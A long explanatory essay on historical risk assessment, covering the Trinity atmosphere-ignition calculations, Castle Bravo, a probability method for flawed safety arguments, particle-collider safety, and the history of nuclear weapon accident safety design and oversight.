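*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, another member of the group and an authority on fusion in stars. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago arm of the project. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how readily two nitrogen nuclei would react and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". That soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he returned. Emil Konopinski, another physicist on the project, later made more thorough calculations.

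### The energy balance in report LA-602

The fullest public version of the argument is LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945.

The argument compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a region of hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The safety factor is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, so the reaction dies out wherever the factor is above 1.

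The rate of gain per nucleus is proportional to n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q, where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy each fusion releases. The cross-section, σ, is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, and the brackets mean an average over all collisions. Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists assumed that every direct hit would cause fusion. They also assumed that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although many would release less. A 2026 essay on the physics, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, notes that the true cross-section is probably always less than half what they assumed.

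The energy loss comes mainly from electrons, which break free of their atoms in air this hot and give off radiation each time they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes. At lower temperatures the loss is thousands of times larger than the gain. The margin shrinks as the air gets hotter, and at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, the safety factor (the ratio of loss to gain) falls to 1.6, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found disquieting.

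No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature, so the safety margin was larger than the factor of 1.6 suggests. The fusing nitrogen would release helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air before they stop. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 114 metres across, because many of these nuclei would escape from a smaller one and take their energy with them. The 2026 essay estimates that the Trinity bomb was too weak to do this by a factor of about 100 million. In a ball that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and take more energy from them.

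The physicists nevertheless ended by warning that they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They wanted more experiments because the argument was complex and rested on few measurements. They were right to give this warning, because exaggerating every number protects against errors in those numbers but not against a process nobody has thought of.

### What the physicists knew before the test

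LA-602 was written after the test, so it does not show what anyone knew in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but only references to it have surfaced. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan also prints, suspects that Bethe was by then tired of the subject and played down the earlier concern.

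Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe in this respect, so he had a reason to make the earlier uncertainty look large. At the Trinity test site, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought it had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than expected.

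Bethe (1946) argued publicly that March, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star reaches about 20 million. Even in the star, the most important reactions take millions of years. Bethe conceded that astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory, and called for a fresh calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb. Teller requested one in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and a group under the physicist Gregory Breit reached the same conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and were set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

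### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck, who was writing for *American Weekly*, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. He said the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the larger figure corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths and the smaller one to about 800. Neither death estimate counts people who would have been born later.

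The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975. Bethe replied that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that he also denied there had ever been a three-in-a-million probability.

Bethe was almost certainly right about the calculation. The energy balance gives a ratio, and there is no physical basis for converting a safety factor of 1.6 into odds. Bethe also recalled that Compton never saw the detailed work. Compton's figure is best read as the amount of doubt he was willing to tolerate, as he remembered it fourteen years later and a journalist reported it. But "no chance whatever" is stronger than what Bethe said soon after the war. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

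### Who accepted the risk

Compton is the most senior person known to have weighed the danger before the test, and his authority came from running a laboratory. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no evidence the scientists ever raised the danger with civilian leaders. Britain was a partner in the project and the Soviet Union had spies inside it, but most other governments and the public could not object because they did not know about the bomb.

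Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and people who wanted the bomb to work may have accepted a reassuring answer too easily. Ord also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, was entitled to decide for everyone else whether the check was good enough.

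Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so a few more weeks of checking could not have let it build the bomb first. The war with Japan was still a reason not to delay. Compton himself rejected the usual defence, that the project was racing Germany. He told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Hitler may have heard more about the danger of a runaway chain reaction than any American president. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stay under control and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. The concern probably had little effect on German policy, since Inside Science attributes the decline of the German bomb project largely to logistics.

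Ord proposes two checks that the Americans could have made without breaking secrecy. One group could have built the strongest possible case against the test, and another could have worked through the problem without seeing the first calculations. Both would have cost very little compared with the $2 billion project.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, scientists from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the first test of the Castle series. They expected it to yield about 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). It yielded 15, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had wrongly assumed that one of them would add almost nothing to the yield.

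Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), puts the number of overexposed island residents at about 665. The authorities evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 American servicemen (National Security Archive, *Castle BRAVO at 70*), so most of the overexposed residents apparently stayed where they were. The fallout also sickened 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom later died (Pierce, 2024, *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test in Bikini*). National Cancer Institute experts estimated in 2010 that fallout from all the Marshall Islands tests might account for up to 1.6 per cent of cancers, or about 170 cases, among islanders alive between 1948 and 1970 (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

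The error in the predicted yield only partly explains these exposures. Kunkle and Ristvet found a message dated 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave 15 megatons as an upper limit that safety planners should allow for. The planners used upper limits to protect their own staff, and the scientific commander, William Ogle, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud nearly as big as Bravo's, so the atolls would probably have received fallout even if Bravo had matched its predicted yield.

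Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC, blamed an unexpected shift in the wind. The task force's weather officers objected, because their forecast had been off by only about ten degrees, within the normal error. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the designers. But their account makes the planning look worse, because a safe plan would have allowed for an ordinary forecasting error.

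Ord uses Bravo to question how far anyone should have trusted the ignition calculation. Los Alamos had spent longer on the Bravo design and knew more about fusion by then, yet still made a major error. The comparison is fair as a warning about expert confidence, but the two calculations had different purposes. The 6-megaton figure was a best guess, whereas LA-602 deliberately exaggerated every danger it identified. Designers who treated Bravo the same way would have counted all the lithium as fuel. Their upper limit did hold, though only just.

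### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this kind of mistake in an estimate of risk. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. But the catastrophe could happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

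P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000001001.

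That is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. In the table, the reader's two estimates stay the same and only the report's figure changes.

| Risk according to the report | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 1 million |

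Once the report's figure is well below 1 in a million, lowering it further barely changes the total probability of disaster. Reducing that total requires making a flaw in the report less likely, or showing that disaster would be unlikely even if the report were flawed.

A second argument can help a great deal. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the second term falls to 1 in a billion. Real arguments are rarely fully independent, because physicists share theories and training, but the potential reduction is still a good reason for funding a separate team, as Ord suggests for the wartime project.

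Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Bravo's designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out a reaction that mattered. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

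The probability that an argument is sound is P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that its theory, model and calculation are each good enough. This assumes that calculation errors are independent of the theory and model. To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but many flawed papers are never retracted. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is therefore plausible for a careful argument, though nobody has measured it.

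With the same illustrative inputs, the risk at Trinity would also have been about 1 in a million, which happens to fall between the two versions of Compton's limit. Someone could reasonably have used a probability of that size to express doubt about the argument, even though, as Bethe insisted, it did not come from the physics.

### Particle colliders

Physicists faced the same problem in peacetime with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. These machines collide particles at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, produce a lump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter on contact, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards at the speed of light.

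The physicists' main reply relied on cosmic rays, natural particles that constantly strike the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere. Many carry far more energy than a collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy worlds, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. The argument is strong because it does not require a correct theory of what happens inside the collision.

The cosmic-ray argument still had a gap. Strange matter made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass straight through, whereas strange matter made by two beams colliding head-on could be almost at rest. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter these collisions produced, new stars would absorb it, and those stars would explode. From the observed rate of stellar explosions,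 the team put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of running RHIC.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent. The resulting risk of disaster would exceed the published estimate unless the chance of disaster given an error were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a flaw in the safety argument Brookhaven had relied on. As with Trinity, survival is poor evidence of safety when a disaster would leave nobody to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, since the Earth's fairly late formation would be surprising if such disasters were common. They put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that RHIC was safe still held.

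Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that a tiny black hole made at the LHC would not destroy the Earth, using layers of argument that each cover some of the ways the previous one might fail. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped many like it from cosmic rays without harm. If it were both stable and uncharged, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

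Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It objects that the chance of an error in the estimate must be far larger. The objection is sound, because even if the physics implies a probability that small, nobody should be that confident that the physics is right.

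Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means the probability of disaster, P(X), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flawed argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had yet justified so low a figure, and wanted a wider group of experts to examine the question. The LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009.

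### Are the corrections only guesses?

Numerical limits for known hazards can draw on tests and past failures, but the correction for a possible flaw in a safety argument depends on two numbers that nobody can measure. Ord and colleagues say they have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the argument were flawed. The chance may be far below 1 in 1,000, because a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If it were 1 in a billion, the overall risk in their example would stay at 1 in a billion. For colliders, the cosmic-ray evidence is a good reason to choose a low number, since much of it would still hold if the theory of black holes contained an error.

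*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to rely on either, and people who have to make a decision must use whatever expert judgement they have. This argument justifies using a guess, but it does not show that 1 in 1,000 is the right one.

Another worry is that the method could forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. That answer does not apply to nitrogen fusion or black holes, because physicists had proposed a mechanism for each and somebody had to examine it.

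They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of 1 in a billion is right, the overall risk is (0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. But this calculation assumes that if their method is right, their figure of 1 in a million is right too, and that figure depends on the same two guesses.

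## Designing for accidents: nuclear weapon safety

Engineers trying to stop finished bombs from exploding by mistake soon had dozens of accidents to learn from, unlike the physicists who had asked whether a bomb might ignite the air. Weapon designers call the engineers' task the always/never problem, because a nuclear weapon must always explode when the president orders it to and never at any other time. The two demands conflict because most devices that block an accidental explosion can also block an intended one. For example, if a safety switch sticks one time in a thousand, one weapon in a thousand will be a dud.

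Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical safety, wanted missile warheads to carry an extra switch that would close only when it sensed a real launch. The Army objected in the late 1950s because it thought the switch would make the warhead less reliable, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (2014). Sandia's engineers also caused offence by calling such switches "goofproofers". Air Force officers told them that the service had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

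### Readiness and exposure to accidents

Crews carried the first bombs with the nuclear core removed and inserted it shortly before use. With the core out, a crash could destroy the bomb but could not cause a nuclear explosion. The first recorded American nuclear weapon accident happened in February 1950, when the crew of a failing B-36 dropped one of these bombs into the Pacific before bailing out over British Columbia. By 1960, more than thirty accidents and lesser incidents had followed.

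In the late 1950s the laboratories moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which left the factory with the core already inside the explosives. These were ready for immediate use, but their safety now depended on switches. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that it "approaches zero". But a Sandia study the next year described safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because an absolutely safe weapon would be useless. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces these documents.

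The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion is roughly the number of accidents multiplied by the chance that any one of them sets off a weapon. Sealed-pit weapons made such an explosion possible just as the armed services were adopting practices that made accidents more frequent. During the 1960s the Air Force kept some B-52 bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. It also stored weapons at many overseas bases, which meant more flights, loading and maintenance. In 1958, after an accident at an American base in Morocco, the diplomat George Vest warned that accidents would increase as Western Europe became "saturated with nuclear stockpiles".

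### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 from the airborne alert force broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons. The breakup pulled out safety pins that should have stayed in place until the crew chose to release the bombs.

The first bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence on the way down. It landed almost intact. An electrical switch still set to "safe" kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts.

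Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. The switch had worked as intended, but Jones noted that short circuits and human error had left similar switches armed on other flights. The break-up of the aircraft had defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms at once. An estimate that treated the four failures as independent and multiplied their probabilities would have made the risk look far too small.

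In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village in southern Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive says this happened to three bombs, but Weaver's figure of two fits better, because searchers recovered two unexploded bombs, one on land and one from the sea. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

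Two years later a B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from Thule air base in Greenland, killing one of its crew. The fire destroyed all four bombs and contaminated the ice, but again there was no nuclear explosion. Workers removed about 237,000 cubic feet (6,700 cubic metres) of ice, snow, water and debris.

The Pentagon had treated airborne alert flights as essential for years, but it ended them the day after the Thule crash. No American nuclear weapon scattered plutonium in an accident over the next 22 years, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Most weapons in service were still older designs, so much of the improvement must have come from keeping bombs out of the air.

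### The limits of 1968

An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed limiting the annual probability of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. Later specifications set a limit of 1 in a million, but it was often unclear whether this applied to a weapon, an accident, a year or the whole stockpile.

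Carl Walske chaired the committee linking the Pentagon to the AEC. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Walske reasoned that if the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 could have a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion. He thought no politician would accept that risk. In March 1968 he set separate limits for normal conditions and for accidents, which applied until the weapon received its first arming signal or, for a missile warhead, until launch.

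| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
| Accident, such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1 million per weapon, each time |

A bomb's conventional explosive has to go off at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly, but a crash or fire is more likely to set it off at one point. Another criterion required that, if this happened, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT be no more than 1 in a million. Designers had to achieve this "one-point safety" through the shape and materials of the nuclear parts, without relying on a removable safety device.

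The chance of at least one explosion among n weapons, each with a chance p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When the total is small, this is almost exactly n × p. For a stockpile of 30,000 weapons in normal conditions, the limit therefore allows

30,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000 over the weapons' lifetime.

Thirty accidents, each involving one weapon, happen to give the same answer:

30 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

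If each of those accidents involved four bombs, as at Palomares and Thule, the chance would rise to about 1 in 8,300. Walske's limit for accidents did not restrict the number of accidents the services could have. An air force that flew twice as many armed flights might double the risk to the public even though every weapon still met the standard.

Nobody could use the accident record to check whether the weapons met Walske's requirement. The next table shows how likely a nuclear explosion would have been in thirty single-weapon accidents if the weapons had been much less safe than he required.

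| True chance of an explosion in each accident | Chance of at least one in 30 accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.003% |

Even if the weapons had been a thousand times more dangerous than the limit allowed, there would still have been a 97 per cent chance of no explosion. It would take about 3 million accidents without an explosion to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an explosion in an accident was below 1 in a million, by the calculation used earlier for naval reactors.

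Walske did not expect his limits to add to the cost or development time of weapons. In 1972 Army officials showed him a slide that set the limit for a new anti-missile system at 1 in 100,000 per accident. They had kept 1 in a million for the warhead and allowed the rest for the equipment around it. Walske objected, and asked whether they could support even the weaker figure. A joint team then found that a single electrical fault could operate the launch circuits of the system's Sprint missile. The Army corrected what it could and forbade crews to connect the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

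### Strong links and weak links

A new safety group at Sandia began burning and crushing weapon parts in 1968. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts could force switches closed. The engineers realised that they could never list every accident or predict how existing parts would behave in each, so they set out to design weapons that would fail in a predictable way.

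Sandia developed the resulting system, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, in 1972. It isolates the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The arming signal has to pass through tough switches called strong links. Older switches often responded to the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, which a loose wire could deliver. A strong link responds only to a complicated pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store this pattern, and the strong link locks permanently if it receives a wrong one.

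No barrier can survive every fire, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part that fails early and that the weapon cannot explode without. This may be a capacitor that stores electrical charge for the detonators. It stops working at a temperature well below the one that would destroy the barrier or the strong links, so a fire disables the weapon before the other protections fail.

Each weapon has two strong links. One requires a person to supply a code, and the other responds to the motion of a real flight. Engineers can show by testing and analysis that one strong link will fail to protect the weapon less than once in 1,000 accidents. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is below Walske's limit of 1 in a million. But an additional 1 in 100,000 chance that a single event defeats both would raise the total to about 11 times the limit. Goldsboro had shown how one event could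 defeat several protections. Sandia tried to prevent this by making the strong links respond to different signals, but Weaver concedes that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

Strong links cannot stop a crash from setting off the conventional explosive and scattering plutonium. Such an explosion could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one for a fire, and published estimates of the clean-up cost started at about half a billion dollars. To reduce this risk, the laboratories developed an insensitive explosive, which entered service in 1979. The older kind may detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the new one requires at least 1,200. But the new explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be larger and heavier.

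### Why the retrofits took so long

By the end of 1973 Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, had concluded that the older air-delivered bombs needed urgent attention. He first had to persuade his own laboratory. In February 1974 two of its vice-presidents opposed a retrofit, arguing that it would suggest Sandia had made mistakes and would take money from new research. They also expected new weapons to replace the old ones eventually.

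That November another vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the AEC anyway. He asked it to retire or modify seven types of weapon, replace four more, and keep them off quick-reaction alert in the meantime unless national security absolutely required it. Stevens, who had managed Sandia's safety department, describes the response as "mostly delaying actions". When Pentagon and AEC officials came to see the burned circuit boards, they reacted so angrily that, in his words, "their comments defied reason".

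The services had practical reasons to resist. Retrofits cost money that could buy new weapons, and taking a bomb off alert reduced readiness. The danger also seemed remote because no accident had caused a nuclear explosion. Partly for that reason, senior officials decided to commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually after a review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict how the existing weapons would behave in some accidents.

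The first bomb with the new safety system entered service in 1977, but the government did not begin modifying older weapons until 1984. A presidential task group called that delay "distressing" because the technology had existed since 1973. The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers waiting on the ground, ready to take off. From 1974 engineers warned that a fire during an engine-start drill could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Washington Post (1990) reported that in May 1990 scientists unanimously urged a Senate subcommittee to have the missile removed from alert bombers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had it removed that June.

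Sandia's engineers could identify an unsafe weapon but lacked the technical authority to withdraw it, whereas Rickover could refuse to approve an unsafe reactor design. Persistence could sometimes win changes. Around 1970 an AEC official named Richard Shay formally dissented from a review of the Navy's Polaris missile because a crew member might be able to tamper with its launch circuits. The other dissenters gave up after the Navy proposed a partial solution, but Shay did not, and the Pentagon eventually made the Navy spend millions of dollars on changes to the fleet.

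### What the Drell panel found

Congress had meanwhile asked three physicists to examine the whole stockpile: Sidney Drell, the Nobel laureate Charles Townes, and John Foster, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. They reported in December 1990 that only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had the modern detonation safety system and only 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. The others had fallen short of official standards or the best available design for years.

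Earlier computer programs had modelled explosions in two dimensions. New three-dimensional simulations showed that some warheads had a greater risk of accidental detonation than designers had believed.

The panel questioned how the government reviewed weapon safety. The service that used a weapon chaired the group that studied it, and most members were serving officers or civilians who reported to that service. They could damage their careers by objecting. The panel proposed permanent "red teams" of people from outside the weapon's development team, who would look for flaws and could take disputes directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. It also wanted managers to have to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than point to a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

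Its hardest case was the Navy's new Trident II missile, which packed its warheads around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. If a crane dropped the missile during loading, the motor might explode and set off the warheads' conventional explosive. In 1983 the Navy had rejected insensitive explosive because it would have meant about 10 per cent less range, a smaller yield, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Safer fuel for that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. The panel called for a full review before production resumed, and noted that crews could avoid the loading hazard by fitting the warheads after the missile was in its tube. Cheney had already defended the warhead as safe when "properly and safely deployed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and the Navy kept the design.

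Some critics thought the government was spending too much on weapon safety. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* put the risk of dying in a nuclear weapon accident at very roughly a millionth of the risk from other accidents, and argued that the real purpose of the safety drive was to protect jobs and budgets. The group, which campaigns against the weapons laboratories, had a reasonable point about institutional motives. Its risk comparison is weaker, because expected deaths depend mainly on the chance of a nuclear explosion, and the panel said nobody could confirm that this chance was as low as 1 in a million for every possible accident.

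### Are serious accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are both complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow thought the world should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

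In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying why some organisations, such as air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers, had so few accidents despite dangerous work (Roberts, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*). *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions this school emphasises, including backup systems, constant training, a strong safety culture, learning from near misses, and giving the people closest to a danger the authority to act.

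The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces should have suited the high-reliability school, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid disaster, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The resulting alarm rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

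Sagan also examined why a bomber was near Thule in 1968. The Air Force kept one flying over the base's early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether an attack had silenced the station. This backup was meant to prevent false alarms, but if the bomber had crashed into the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders in the United States would have seen what looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

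La Porte and Rochlin replied that Sagan had set up a false choice. They had described how some organisations achieve very good safety records, and had never claimed that good management could eliminate accidents. Near misses are also hard to interpret, because in each one some protections failed and at least one worked. In the bear incident, Sagan can point to the danger, and his opponents to the officer on the runway as an example of someone close to a problem acting in time.

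Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that lessons from the Berkeley studies are of much use for complex, high-risk systems. The always/never problem suggests one reason for caution. A bomb that explodes more reliably when ordered may also explode more easily by accident, so an organisation can be very reliable at its main task without being safe.

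The weapons' history supports Perrow on how accidents happen, since protections that looked separate failed together at Goldsboro. It also supports Sagan on how slowly organisations learn when the lesson is expensive or embarrassing. But it gives less support to the idea that disaster was inevitable. Removable cores had made a nuclear explosion in a crash impossible, ending airborne alert removed a class of accidents, and weak links made the outcome of a fire easier to predict. Each change made the system simpler or less tightly coupled, which is the remedy that follows from Perrow's theory.

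### Official assessments since the Cold War

In 2014 Weaver, a Sandia engineer writing in a personal capacity, described the safety of the American arsenal as fairly robust. The government had retired or modernised the older weapons, and the laboratories assessed the rest with computer models and tests of parts. At a workshop in 2012, one specialist said that warhead safety was "not something I lose sleep over". Most participants worried more about security, cost, and command and control.

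Errors by the people handling the weapons support that view. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unguarded for hours. In 2008 a maintenance crew in a Wyoming missile silo discovered that a fire had burned there unnoticed five days earlier. The fire had destroyed cables leading to the missile but had not harmed the warhead.

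Money still limits how safe the designs can become. The programme to refurbish the B61 bomb added new strong and weak links, but its managers put aside more substantial safety proposals because of the cost and time involved. The laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s, and by the mid-2000s many experienced staff had left. Engineers refurbishing a Trident warhead had to work out why their predecessors had made particular safety choices. Weaver warns that future accidents or studies may expose flaws, because most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their weapons were safe.

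## Approving each use: nuclear systems in space

American officials approve spacecraft that carry nuclear material one launch at a time, because these spacecraft are rare and most differ from the last one in route, rocket or power source. Walske, by contrast, could set one limit for thousands of similar warheads. Until 2019 the White House made the decision on each launch, which typically took more than six years. Since then, NASA has been able to approve many of its own launches.

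### Plutonium generators and reactors

Most nuclear-powered American spacecraft have carried radioisotope generators, which turn some of the heat from decaying plutonium-238 into electricity. The generators do not use a chain reaction, and nobody can switch the decay off.

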